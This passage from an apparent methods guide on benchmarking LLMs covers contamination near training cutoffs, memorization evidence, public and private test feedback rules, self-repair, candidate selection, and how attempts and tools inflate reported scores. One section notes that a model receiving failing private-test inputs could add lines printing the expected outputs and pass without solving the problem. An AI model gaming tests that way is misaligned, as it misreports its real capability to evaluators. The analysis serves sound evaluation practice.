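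DeepSeek-R1 is a questionable control for the older models. The study lists its cutoff as later than the newest problem, which is from April 2025, but DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) lists the original's cutoff as October 2023 and that of the revised version, R1-0528, as July 2024. If October 2023 is right, R1 shares GPT-4o's cutoff and may have its own leakage drop at that date. Subtracting that drop would make GPT-4o's excess drop look too small. The effect seems minor, since the estimate is 8.6 points with DeepSeek-R1 as the only control and 9.4 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

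The 9 points also can't be subtracted from GPT-4o's published score as a correction, because they describe a jump near the cutoff, and leakage may be larger or smaller on older problems. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* tried to estimate the total leakage in two ways. The first used an early GPT-4 model as a control because its cutoff came before all the problems, but its scores moved too differently from GPT-4o's over time to be a good match. The second extended the trend from the later problems backwards, and the corrections for two versions of GPT-4o ranged from −17.5 to +17.2 points, depending on the curve used.

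An experiment with planted leakage shows that the jump can be more than twice the true effect. Researchers trained two copies of a Qwen model on invented news documents about forecasting questions, and only the first copy's documents included the outcomes. The measured jump in the first copy was 0.052, while the average inflation on the affected questions was 0.024. The documents had also made the first copy lean towards answering "no", which hurt it on later questions and widened the gap.

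How much contamination can raise a score depends on how often the model saw the material. Hubble, a family of models built for research on memorization, includes pairs that differ only in whether the developers inserted benchmark questions and answers into the training data. For the 8-billion-parameter pair, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* calculates a gain of 1.1 points from one copy, about 21 points from 16 copies and 40 from 256. Those benchmarks are question-answering tests, so the numbers don't apply directly to code.

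### Rewriting the problems

Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini reword the 400 problems in LiveCodeBench's first release so that the same algorithm still solved each one, and they kept the original dates. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower on the original problems dated after the cutoff, but their scores on the reworded problems showed no clear drop.

This result fits memorization of the original text. If the drop occurred because later contests were harder, it should have remained after the rewriting, because the rewritten problems need the same solutions. This argument assumes that rewriting the problems did not change their difficulty, but a new statement can be clearer or more confusing than the old one, and o4-mini may have treated easy and hard problems differently. Zhang and colleagues also base their conclusion on the shape of monthly curves, which is less precise than an estimated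 change with an uncertainty interval.

They found the same pattern with scientific papers, where they had more data. They generated 1,643 reasoning questions from mathematics and physics papers and tested eight models on them. Accuracy averaged 2.2 points higher on papers from after the cutoff. When they blanked out words in the abstracts and asked models to fill them in, scores usually fell after the cutoff. In one set of these fill-in questions, scores fell by 3.8 points for GPT-4o mini, 5.3 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

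Zhang and colleagues state that a model may be contaminated even if its score doesn't drop on rewritten questions. They also examined OLMo 2, whose training data is public, on 40 papers known to be in that data. They used influence functions, which estimate which training documents contributed most to an answer. The source paper ranked first among 10,000 documents in 77.5% of cases for the fill-in questions, but in only 17.5% for the rewritten ones. The model had trained on the papers in both cases, but its answers to the rewritten questions drew on them less directly.

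In the comparison with controls, GPT-4o's score drops more than the contests' difficulty would explain, and the rewriting experiment links the drop to the wording of the problems. The simplest explanation for both results is that GPT-4o memorized contest problems. Neither design measures how well it would have scored without memorizing them.

Recognizing a problem is also different from being able to solve it. He et al. compared paraphrased versions of 100 CheckerBench tasks with versions that also had identifiers in the code renamed. In a separate test on the code alone, the renaming cut the share of vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.8 could name from 10% to 1%, and the share that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could name from 8% to 1%. With one attempt at each of the 100 tasks, the net number solved fell by only three for Claude Opus 4.8 and two for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which could easily be chance.

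### Newer mathematics contests

The AIME takes place once a year, so choosing a date window means choosing which years' problems to use. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested a range of small open models on the 2024 and 2025 problems, with ten runs per model. Most scored lower on the 2025 problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 52.3% to 39.0%, and a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with a method called Oat-Zero fell from 28.0% to 8.8%.

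Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the larger drops in score as overfitting, but they also describe AIME 2025 as the harder test, so the raw drops could reflect overfitting, difficulty or both. Comparing each trained model with the model it started from is more informative, because both are scored on the same tests.

| Trained model | Starting point | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
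| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 points | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| s1.1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7 | 13.7 |

The first four models were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's correct attempts, and the last two on worked solutions written by stronger models. The gains of LIMR and Oat-Zero disappear on the 2025 problems, while the other four models keep theirs. Training or tuning that happened to suit AIME 2024 seems a more likely reason for the lost gains than a harder test. A harder test could shrink a gain, particularly when scores are already below 10%, but Open Reasoner Zero improved by almost 16 points on the same 30 problems. Developers can overfit to a contest without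 training on its problems if they repeatedly check their models on it and keep the settings that score best.

A model's released weights can't contain memorized problems from a contest held after the release. Zhong and colleagues use HMMT February 2026, a US mathematics competition, together with AIME 2025. Qwen released its Qwen3 models in 2025, so the original weights can't contain the 2026 problems. A Qwen3-14B model with extra mathematics training scores 68.4 on AIME 2025 and 48.9 on HMMT, while the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B scores 9.0 on AIME and 21.2 on HMMT. The difference between the two contests evidently varies by model, so subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for it, and a comparison requires testing every model on the new contest.

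### Models newer than the newest LiveCodeBench problem

LiveCodeBench's newest problems are from April 2025, so the benchmark has no clean window for a model with a later cutoff. The cutoffs in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* show that little of the benchmark is clean for recent models.

| Model | Documented cutoff | Later problems in release_v6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | October 2024 to April 2025 |
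| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | February to April 2025 (131 problems) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | April 2025 only |
| Kimi-K2.6 | April 2025 | none |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | none |

A model's training cutoff matters more here than its age. Three months of problems still postdate Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data, if its documented cutoff covers all of that data. For GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, restricting the test to problems from February to May 2025 makes the score less precise and still doesn't rule out that the model trained on those problems.

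The comparison with controls can't be used for these models either, because it needs problems from before and after the cutoff. On LiveCodeBench, they can only serve as controls for older models. A clean coding score for them requires problems from later contests, and for LeetCode problems an evaluator would also have to write new private tests.

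## Deciding whether the model may use public tests and execution feedback

After choosing the problems, the evaluator has to decide what the model may do with the public tests before it gives a final answer. The model may be allowed only to read them, or the harness may also run programs on them. There are few public tests per problem. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 2.64 for LiveCodeBench.

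### Five rules, from strictest to loosest

Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum of two different entries in a list of integers. The public tests are the lists [3, 5, 2] and [4, 4, 1], and the answer to both is 8. A model may take "different entries" to mean different values and remove duplicates, so that its program returns 5 instead of 8 for [4, 4, 1]. Or its program may start the running maximum at 0, which works on both public tests but fails on a private test in which every number is negative.

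The strictest rule removes the examples from the prompt. The model then has only the words "two different entries" to go on, and more of its programs will remove duplicates.

LiveCodeBench's standard setup shows the model the examples as text but does not run its program before grading. A careful reading can still reveal details of the problem, such as that equal values are allowed when an example contains 4, 4, 1.

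A looser rule lets the harness run several candidate programs on the public tests and submit one that passes, without showing the model the results. This filtering discards the programs that remove duplicates and keeps those that start at 0.

Under a repair rule, the harness shows the model that its program printed 5 for the input 4, 4, 1 instead of the expected 8. The model then rewrites the program, and the loop usually stops once both public tests pass, even if the new program still starts at 0.

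The loosest rule lets the model write and run its own tests. It could try −4, −1, −7 and find that its program returns 0. The model has to work out that the answer should be −5, because the problem doesn't give expected outputs for inputs the model makes up.

The following numbers are invented to show how much the scores can differ. With the examples in the prompt, 40% of the model's programs are correct, 35% wrongly remove duplicates and 25% wrongly start at 0. Without the examples, 30% are correct. Repair corrects 60% of the programs that remove duplicates and turns the other 40% into programs that start at 0. When the model also writes its own tests, it fixes half of the programs that start at 0.

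| Rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples removed | assumed | 30% |
| Examples shown as text | assumed | 40% |
| Candidates filtered on the public tests | 40 / (40 + 25) | 61.5% |
| Failed programs repaired | 40 + 0.6 × 35 | 61% |
| Repair plus the model's own tests | 61 + 0.5 × 39 | 80.5% |

The harness submits one program in every row, so an evaluator could report any of these results as pass@1.

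### Feedback from private tests

A harness should not return results from the private tests before the model submits its final answer, because those tests decide the score. Even feedback that says only "wrong" helps the model. If it has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt and can retry after a failure, up to five attempts in total, its chance of solving the problem rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The resulting score is pass@5, even if the evaluator reports it under another name.

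More detailed feedback leaks more information about the private tests. If the harness returns a failing input with its expected output, the model can add a line that prints that output for that input. For a problem with 17 private tests, the model would need at most 17 such repairs to write a program that could pass them all without solving the problem.

Pinto, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *HEART*, openly used a one-bit signal of this kind to test whether emotionally worded prompts help models correct their answers. On AIME 2025 and several other question sets, the harness generated ten candidates per round for up to five rounds and stopped when one matched the answer key. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.8% on AIME 2025, where a problem counted as solved if any of up to 50 candidates was correct. Pinto and colleagues describe these results as an upper bound on what the model can generate.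 They gave the competing prompts the same signal, so the comparison between prompts is reasonable, but the 90.8% isn't comparable with an ordinary AIME score. For LiveCodeBench, they refined programs on unit tests and kept the official hidden tests for final grading.

Tests labeled "public" aren't always separate from the tests used for grading. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) splits each LiveCodeBench problem's test cases at random and calls half of them public. With the 17 tests per problem that Jain and colleagues report, the model gets feedback from eight or nine tests instead of two or three. A program must pass both halves to count as correct, so the model gets feedback from about half of the tests that decide its score. Xu and colleagues do something similar on a smaller scale with TACO, a coding benchmark that has no public tests, by treating the first grading test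 as public.

### LiveCodeBench's self-repair scenario

In the self-repair scenario, the model first writes a program. If the program fails, Jain and colleagues prompt the model again for a short explanation of the error and a corrected version. After a wrong answer, this second prompt includes the failing input, the program's output and the expected output. After a crash it includes the input and the error message, and after a timeout only the input.

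The official LiveCodeBench code takes this feedback from the saved results of the code-generation run and allows one repair per program. Since that run uses the grading tests, the model may see a private test input and its expected answer. The model attempts a repair only when the grader has found the program wrong. A problem counts as solved if either the original program or the repaired one is correct, so the self-repair score can't be lower than the code-generation score.

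Gains from self-repair varied a lot in the original experiments. On medium problems, GPT-4-Turbo rose from 24.5% to 36.9%, while Gemini Pro rose only from 8.5% to 9.4%. GPT-4-Turbo fixed about 16% of its wrong programs and Gemini Pro about 1%. Across models, the code-generation and self-repair scores had a correlation of 0.98, so the ranking hardly changed. Comparing one model's self-repair score with another's code-generation score would still be badly misleading, because GPT-4-Turbo's own two scores differ by 12 points.

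### Filtering candidates on the public tests

Public tests can improve results even when the model receives no feedback from them. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) introduced PlanSearch, which asks a model for observations about a problem, combines them into many different plans and turns each plan into a program. On LiveCodeBench problems from May to September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.3% with one ordinary attempt and 77.0% with PlanSearch and 200 submissions per problem. When the harness first discarded programs that failed a public test, PlanSearch reached 77.1% with only 20 submissions per problem.

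The pass@k formula shows why so few submissions are enough. Suppose a model writes 200 programs, of which 5 are correct and 150 fail a public test. Twenty drawn at random from all 200 have a 41% chance of including a correct one. Twenty drawn at random from the 50 that pass the public tests have a 93% chance.

The 77.1% is a pass@20 score, so a user who needs one program would still have to choose among 20. Filtering also doesn't reduce the compute needed to write the programs, since PlanSearch usually produces 300 to 400 per problem before the harness discards any.

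Xu and colleagues compared two ways for the harness to choose which program to submit. They sampled 32 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem from August 2024 to February 2025. For each program, the model also wrote one test, with an input and an expected output. In the first condition, the harness ran every program on all the model's tests and submitted the one that passed the most. In the second, it first discarded the programs that failed a public test. The table includes versions of the models that Xu and colleagues trained to write better tests.

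| Model | One attempt | Selected with the model's own tests | Selected with public and own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.4% | 22.0% | 30.1% |
| The same after training | 20.6% | 27.5% | 38.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.6% | 43.0% | 46.2% |
| The same after training | 37.0% | 48.8% | 54.8% |

Access to the public tests adds between 3 and 11 points, even though every condition chooses from the same 32 programs. For the untrained 7B model, selecting with the public tests alone gives 46.0%, and adding the model's own tests barely raises that score. The two or three public tests were more useful than the model's 32 because they were more reliable.

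A test that the model writes can have the wrong expected output, in which case it counts against correct programs. Xu and colleagues call the rate of such tests the soundness error, α. They define the counterexample rate, δ, as the chance that a test is right and exposes a given wrong program, taking the wrong program that is hardest to expose. If δ is larger than α, the tests are independent and at least one of the N candidates is correct, the chance of selecting a wrong program is at most

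(N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2),

where K is the number of tests. More tests help only if they are right often enough. The bound is loose at the size of the experiment, though. With 32 candidates and 32 tests, it falls below 100% only when δ exceeds α by more than 0.46, so it can't predict the gains in the table.

Other selection methods run all the candidates on model-written inputs and compare the results with each other instead of with predicted outputs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) tests methods of both kinds with 8 and 64 candidates and reports "Best@k", the score of the program selected from k candidates.

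### Feedback, extra samples and selection in S\*

Many published methods combine repair with sampling and selection, so their headline gain doesn't measure the effect of feedback alone. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, *S\**, on the 511 problems in LiveCodeBench's release_v2. For each problem, S\* generates 16 programs and repairs each one for up to two rounds, using its output and error messages on the public tests. It stops repairing a program once that program passes all the public tests.

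To select a program, S\* runs the candidates on model-written inputs and groups those that give the same outputs. For each pair of groups, a language model writes inputs on which their programs should give different outputs, the harness runs a program from each group, and the language model judges which results are right. The harness submits a program from the group that wins the most comparisons.

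Li and colleagues compare this with two simpler methods. Self-debugging writes one program and repairs it for up to two rounds. Majority voting writes 16 programs, groups them by their outputs and picks one from the largest group.

| Model | One attempt | Self-debugging | Majority vote | Full S\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 51.7% | 46.6% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 47.4% | 59.5% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
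| QwQ-32B-Preview | 62.1% | 59.3% | 67.3% | 76.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1% | 70.1% | 75.8% | 85.7% |
| o1-mini | 76.5% | 79.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |

For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, repair alone adds 1.0 point, and the full method adds 16.6. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which don't reason at length before answering, gain more from repair than from majority voting. The three reasoning models (QwQ, R1-Distill and o1-mini) gain more from majority voting.

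Li and colleagues had GPT-4o mini make the repairs for the reasoning models, so those models' self-debugging scores depend on a much weaker model's edits. The scores therefore don't show that reasoning models can't use feedback.

QwQ's fall from 62.1% to 59.3% is also odd because a correct program passes every valid public test and so needs no repair. If self-debugging stopped once a program passed all the public tests, as S\* does, it could not have broken a correct program unless the harness ran the tests incorrectly. More likely, the two scores come from different first drafts. Li and colleagues ran every experiment once, and 2.8 points is about 14 problems. If the average variance between attempts at the same problem is 0.1, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.0 points.

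The paper's ablations separate the effects better because they change one component at a time. They use problems from August to November 2024 and eight programs per problem. QwQ solves about 50% of these problems with one attempt. Two rounds of repair raise its score from 72.6% to 74.2%. Both figures appear to be pass@8, the share of problems with at least one correct program among eight, since they are far above the single-attempt score. Repair therefore adds 1.6 points to that share, while generating eight programs instead of one adds more than 20.

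The harness then has to find the correct candidate. If it picks at random among the programs that pass the public tests, QwQ scores 64.3%. The selection step from S\* raises this to 69.7%, and it adds 3.2 points for GPT-4o mini. For QwQ, the extra samples matter most, followed by selection, and repair matters much less than either.

Li and colleagues also tried selecting the program that passes the most model-written tests, and they conclude that this is no better than using the public tests alone. Their table gives an average of 53.1% for this method, against 53.8% for public tests. But the table's scores for the four models average 55.3% with this method, and none is lower than the same model's score with public tests. Either the average or one of the scores must be wrong, so the conclusion is doubtful.

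The paper also reports that GPT-4o mini with S\* beats OpenAI's o1-preview by 3.7 points. GPT-4o mini had 16 programs per problem, repairs and a selection step, while o1-preview had none of these. The result shows what the method can do with a cheap model, but it doesn't compare the two models under the same conditions.

### Showing examples and running them

Examples in the prompt help the model interpret the problem. Running a program on them gives new information about that program, which the harness can use to determine whether to stop or continue. An evaluator can allow either without the other, so an experiment that removes the examples from the prompt doesn't measure the value of execution.

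Silva and Perera (2026), in *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, tested both kinds of change on the 80 newest problems in release_v6 (37 hard, 25 medium and 18 easy). They ran GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash at minimal reasoning effort, which leaves little or no reasoning before the answer. They ran each of the four conditions three times.

Two of the conditions prompt the model for a program directly, one with the examples and one without. The third is CodeSIM, an existing framework that plans a solution, runs the program on the public tests and prompts the model to trace a failing test step by step. CodeSIM accepts a program as soon as it passes the public tests. The fourth is the researchers' own DryRUN, which gives the model no examples and never runs code. The model refines a plan twice, writes a program, makes up inputs and traces the program on them.

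| Condition | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, with examples | 40.8% ± 1.9 | 60.4% ± 1.9 | 1,469 |
| Direct, without examples | 46.3% ± 4.5 | 62.9% ± 0.7 | not listed separately |
| CodeSIM | 64.2% ± 7.5 | 74.6% ± 1.9 | 40,976 |
| DryRUN | 67.5% ± 2.5 | 69.6% ± 3.1 | 28,567 |

The ± values are standard deviations across the three runs. Both models scored higher without the examples, by 5.5 and 2.5 points. These differences are about twice their standard errors, but three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard error. But on the easy problems, GPT-5-mini did worse without examples, falling from 83.3% to 75.9%.

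In the condition without examples, Silva and Perera had a language model replace the examples with a description of the input and output format, such as "two space-separated integers". A clearer description of the format could raise the score even if removing the examples did some harm. The experiment does show that these models can manage without worked examples when the prompt describes the format well.

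CodeSIM and DryRUN both score far above the direct conditions, but they also add planning and use about 28 and 19 times as many tokens, respectively. Silva and Perera added DryRUN's steps one at a time for GPT-5-mini on the hard problems. The direct score was 27.9%. A plan raised it to 43.2%, and two rounds of refining the plan raised it to 48.7%. Two rounds of mental tracing added only 0.9 points, and a final clean-up of the code brought the score to 53.2%.

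Most of the gain thus came from planning, which a reasoning model at a higher effort setting would do anyway. CodeSIM's advantage over the direct conditions can't all be due to execution either. Isolating the effect of execution would require running CodeSIM with and without access to the test results, at the same token budget.

Silva and Perera use the term "overconfidence gap" for programs that pass the public tests but fail the private ones. With both models, CodeSIM had the largest gap of any condition on the hard problems. They suggest that CodeSIM accepts flawed programs because the public tests are too easy.

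Execution feedback can do harm, but a larger gap between the number of programs that pass the public tests and the number that are correct doesn't show that it did. Suppose that, of 100 programs, 40 are correct, 20 pass only the public tests and 40 fail a public test. If repair makes 15 of the failing programs correct and gets another 15 to pass only the public tests, the number of correct programs rises from 40 to 55, and the gap rises from 20 to 35. With Gemini 3 Flash, CodeSIM had both the larger gap and the higher score.

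Execution seems to matter more for a weak model. In a small trial with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeSIM solved 13 of the 18 easy problems and DryRUN solved 6. The model often wrote syntax errors, which running the code would expose immediately.

A model that reviews its work without running it can also damage correct programs. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-REDRAFT*, had six models revise their answers to all 1,055 problems in release_v6 for up to 16 rounds, with no execution. Under ordinary self-review, Qwen3-Next fixed 26.5% of its wrong programs and broke 0.3% of its correct ones. Llama 4 Maverick fixed 4.2% and broke 1.7%. If s is the starting score, i the share of wrong programs fixed and r the share of correct programs broken, the final score is

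s(1 − r) + (1 − s)i.

From a starting score of 60%, these rates would take Qwen3-Next to 70.4% and Llama 4 Maverick to 60.7%, so allowing revision can raise one model's score much more than another's.

### Reasoning models at higher effort

The evidence on execution feedback for reasoning models is mixed. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) finds that DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini keep improving over repeated rounds of feedback, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often level off after one or two. This seems to conflict with the S\* result, but in S\* the reasoning models didn't make their own repairs. The newer study also plots cumulative success, which can't fall from one round to the next, so some of the improvement may come from having more attempts.

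*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) tests whether models repair programs better when they also see an execution trace, a record of what the program did as it ran. On 175 LiveCodeBench problems, accuracy was 51.7% with ordinary repair, 52.1% with one trace and 50.9% with all traces. The paper also compares repair with fresh attempts, which solved 29 tasks in a difficult subset, more than either form of repair with traces.

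Part of the reason is that public tests give no further useful feedback once a program passes them. On 27.8% of the difficult subset, ordinary repair produced a program that passed its public tests and failed only private ones. The model was then told only that the program was still wrong. This is again a one-bit signal from the private tests, so these accuracies aren't comparable with scores from a harness that limits feedback to the public tests.

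Feedback can also make up for a poor prompt. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of 50 LiveCodeBench problems on its first attempt, but solved eight after up to five repairs. The paper attributes the initial failures to the problems' difficulty and the required input and output format. Format is probably the main cause, because 18 of the 50 problems were easy. Pinto and colleagues got 60.8% from the same model on hard LiveCodeBench problems, although they allowed many more candidates. A prompt with clearer format instructions might have achieved much of the 16-point gain without execution feedback.

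None of these experiments measures what public-test feedback adds for the strongest current models at full effort. On LiveCodeBench, a model that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points, but the effect could be larger on harder problem sets. A useful test would give one model the same problems and token budget, with and without permission to run the public tests, and let it repair its own code.

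### What to report about code execution

A report should state which tests the model or harness ran before the final answer, which results the model saw, and how the harness chose the program to submit. *Agents that Matter* covers the main points in one sentence: agents may run the public example tests, hidden tests determine correctness, and the metric is pass@1. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes its setup with tools separately from its standard one. With tools, the model can make up to 100 calls to a Python executor that keeps variables between calls, so it can write and run its own tests even if the harness provides none.

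For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's 70.1% with self-debugging, a full statement would contain the following.

| What to state | Entry for the 70.1% |
|---|---|
| Problems | LiveCodeBench release_v2, 511 problems |
| Tests run before the final answer | the public tests supplied with each problem |
| Feedback | program output and error messages |
| Model that made the repairs | GPT-4o mini |
| Rounds of repair | up to two |
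| First drafts per problem | one |
| Program submitted | the last revision |
| Private-test results before the final answer | none |

When a report omits these details, the name of the method often gives a clue. "Self-repair", "self-debugging", "Best@k" and "with tools" all suggest that code ran before the final answer. Token counts can also help. In Silva and Perera's experiment, a direct answer took about 1,500 tokens per problem and CodeSIM took about 41,000, although both results appear as pass@1.

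## Deciding how many attempts and which tools to allow

An evaluator can collect one answer per problem or hundreds, and can let the model use a Python interpreter, a terminal or web search. Published ratings on Codeforces problems for o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, range from 1793 to 2719. Differences in attempts and tools explain part of that range.

### Turning several attempts into one score

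OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports three AIME 2024 scores for o1, the company's first reasoning model. The model averaged 74% (11.1 of 15 questions) with one answer per question, 83% (12.5) with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 93% (13.9) when a learned scoring function was used to rank 1,000 answers.

A fourth method is pass@k. The methods differ in what a user would need to get the same result.

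| Method | How it produces the score | What a user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | mean success rate over all attempts | one attempt, which succeeds at that rate on average |
| Majority vote | grades the most common answer | all k attempts and a way to match answers |
| Scoring model | grades the answer that the model ranks highest | all k attempts and the scoring model |
| Any success | counts the problem if one attempt is correct | the answer key or another reliable check |

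Some tasks come with a reliable check. A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof. Codeforces tells contestants whether a submission passed, so they can try again with a points penalty, whereas AIME contestants get no such feedback.

Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists five scores for each model on its page *Mathematical Reasoning on AIME 2025 (Pass@k and Voting Metrics)*. Four of the five use eight attempts. "Best of 8" presumably means taking the answer that a scoring model ranks highest, and "verifier vote" means a majority vote weighted by that model's scores.

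| Model | One attempt | Majority of 8 | Best of 8 | Verifier vote | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.3 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 87.1 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 90.8 | 96.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 70.0 | 78.3 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.9 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 76.7 |

DeepSeek-R1-0528 trails gpt-oss-120b by 5.2 points with one attempt but ties with it on pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is correct. A user couldn't benefit from that tie, because even with the verifier vote DeepSeek-R1-0528 reaches only 90.8. For DeepSeek-R1-0528 and QwQ-32B, the majority answer was right more often than the answer a scoring model rated highest.

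Extra attempts help some models more than others on programming problems too. In *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark of Codeforces problems, OpenAI's o1-mini solved 26.9% of the problems with one attempt, 39.7% with four and 40.0% with eight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose only from 11.8% with one attempt to 16.1% with eight.

### The gap between two o4-mini ratings

OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 2719 for o4-mini with access to a terminal. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured a rating of 2116 for the same model at high reasoning effort (o4-mini-high), with one attempt and no tools.

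LiveCodeBench Pro, a separate benchmark from LiveCodeBench, has 584 problems in its first edition. They come from Codeforces and from university and school olympiads, not LeetCode. Zheng and colleagues collected the problems during live contests, before solutions appeared online. They label problems with a difficulty of up to 2000 as easy, those up to 3000 as medium and the rest as hard. In 2025, o4-mini-high solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. All the easy and medium percentages in their main table are multiples of 1/71, so each of those scores probably covers only 71 problems.

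The rating comes from the formula that links a contestant's rating r to the chance of solving a problem of difficulty d:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)).

Zheng and colleagues estimate the rating r that best fits the model's successes and failures, using a prior to keep the estimate from becoming extreme. A contestant rated 2719 has an 86% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 2400, while one rated 2116 has a 16% chance, so a 603-point gap is very large.

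Zheng and colleagues describe OpenAI's result as pass@k but don't give k. To see how much of the result extra attempts could explain, they tested o4-mini at medium effort without tools, and its rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. The rating formula predicts an increase of roughly this size. A model has a 6.7% chance of solving a problem rated 458 points above it in one attempt, and a 50% chance in ten independent attempts.

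The 2334 rating is still 385 points below OpenAI's figure. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that tools account for most of this gap. In their appendix on tool use, they go further and call tools "a primary driver" of the highest reported performance, but they give no rating with tools there. They explain that with a terminal, the model could compile its program and run the sample inputs, compare the program with a slow but simple solution on random cases, or enumerate small cases to find a pattern.

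In the appendix, Zheng and colleagues note that o4-mini-high without tools produced an unusually large number of programs that failed to compile. They suggest that the model may have relied on a compiler during training, so training may have done less to teach it to write flawless code. A terminal would expose such errors immediately, so access to one probably would have raised the model's rating somewhat.

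But the 385-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the two ratings also differ in reasoning effort. OpenAI (2025) ran the evaluations for its o3 and o4-mini announcement at high effort, while the 2334 rating is for medium effort. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with one attempt, high effort raised the rating by 323 points. They stopped at three attempts for o4-mini-high because its long reasoning made runs unstable and each pass cost about $200. With ten attempts at high effort, the remaining gap might have been much smaller.

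The problems and the rating method probably differed as well. Within LiveCodeBench Pro, o4-mini-high's rating ranges from 1840 on Codeforces contests open to everyone to 2235 on the site's educational rounds. In live contests, faster solutions earn more points. Zheng and colleagues, whose own method ignores speed, write that some technical reports assume the model types infinitely fast, which adds 200 to 300 points to its rating. They don't establish whether OpenAI's 2719 includes this increase.

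OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a better estimate of the effect of tools, reporting one-attempt Codeforces ratings for two open-weight models with and without a terminal. At high reasoning effort, the terminal raised the larger model's rating from 2463 to 2622 and the smaller one's from 2230 to 2516. At low effort, the larger model gained only 58 points and the smaller one lost 115.

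| Possible difference between the o4-mini ratings | Size in the available evidence |
|---|---|
| Ten attempts instead of one | 541 points for o4-mini at medium effort |
| High effort instead of medium | 323 points for o4-mini with one attempt |
| Type of contest | up to 395 points for o4-mini-high |
| Assuming infinite typing speed | 200 to 300 points, estimated for other reports |
| Terminal | 159 and 286 points for the gpt-oss models at high effort |

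These effects add up to far more than 603 points, so they must overlap or not all apply. For example, a second attempt and a terminal can each help a model fix the same bug. Tools probably explain some of the gap, but the gpt-oss results and the difference in effort suggest that they explain less than 385 points. Running o4-mini-high on the same problems with and without a terminal would show how much tools contribute, but OpenAI has since deprecated the model.

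### AIME scores with and without Python

OpenAI reported that o4-mini scored 99.5% and o3 scored 98.4% on AIME 2025 in one attempt when they could run Python. A majority vote among eight answers raised both scores to 100%. OpenAI warned that these results "should not be compared to the performance of models without tool access". *AgentMath* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools in mathematics, lists both models' scores without tools. The gpt-oss model card gives scores with and without tools at three levels of reasoning effort.

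| Model and effort | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high | 92.7 | 99.5 | 6.8 points |
| o3, high | 88.9 | 98.4 | 9.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 92.5 | 97.9 | 5.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 80.0 | 91.6 | 11.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 50.4 | 72.9 | 22.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 91.7 | 98.7 | 7.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 72.1 | 90.4 | 18.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 37.1 | 57.5 | 20.4 |

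The gains from tools are smaller at high effort partly because the scores are already near 100%. For o4-mini, a gain of 6.8 points removes over 90% of its errors. Tools can also substitute for some of the reasoning, since gpt-oss-120b scores about as well at medium effort with tools as at high effort without them.

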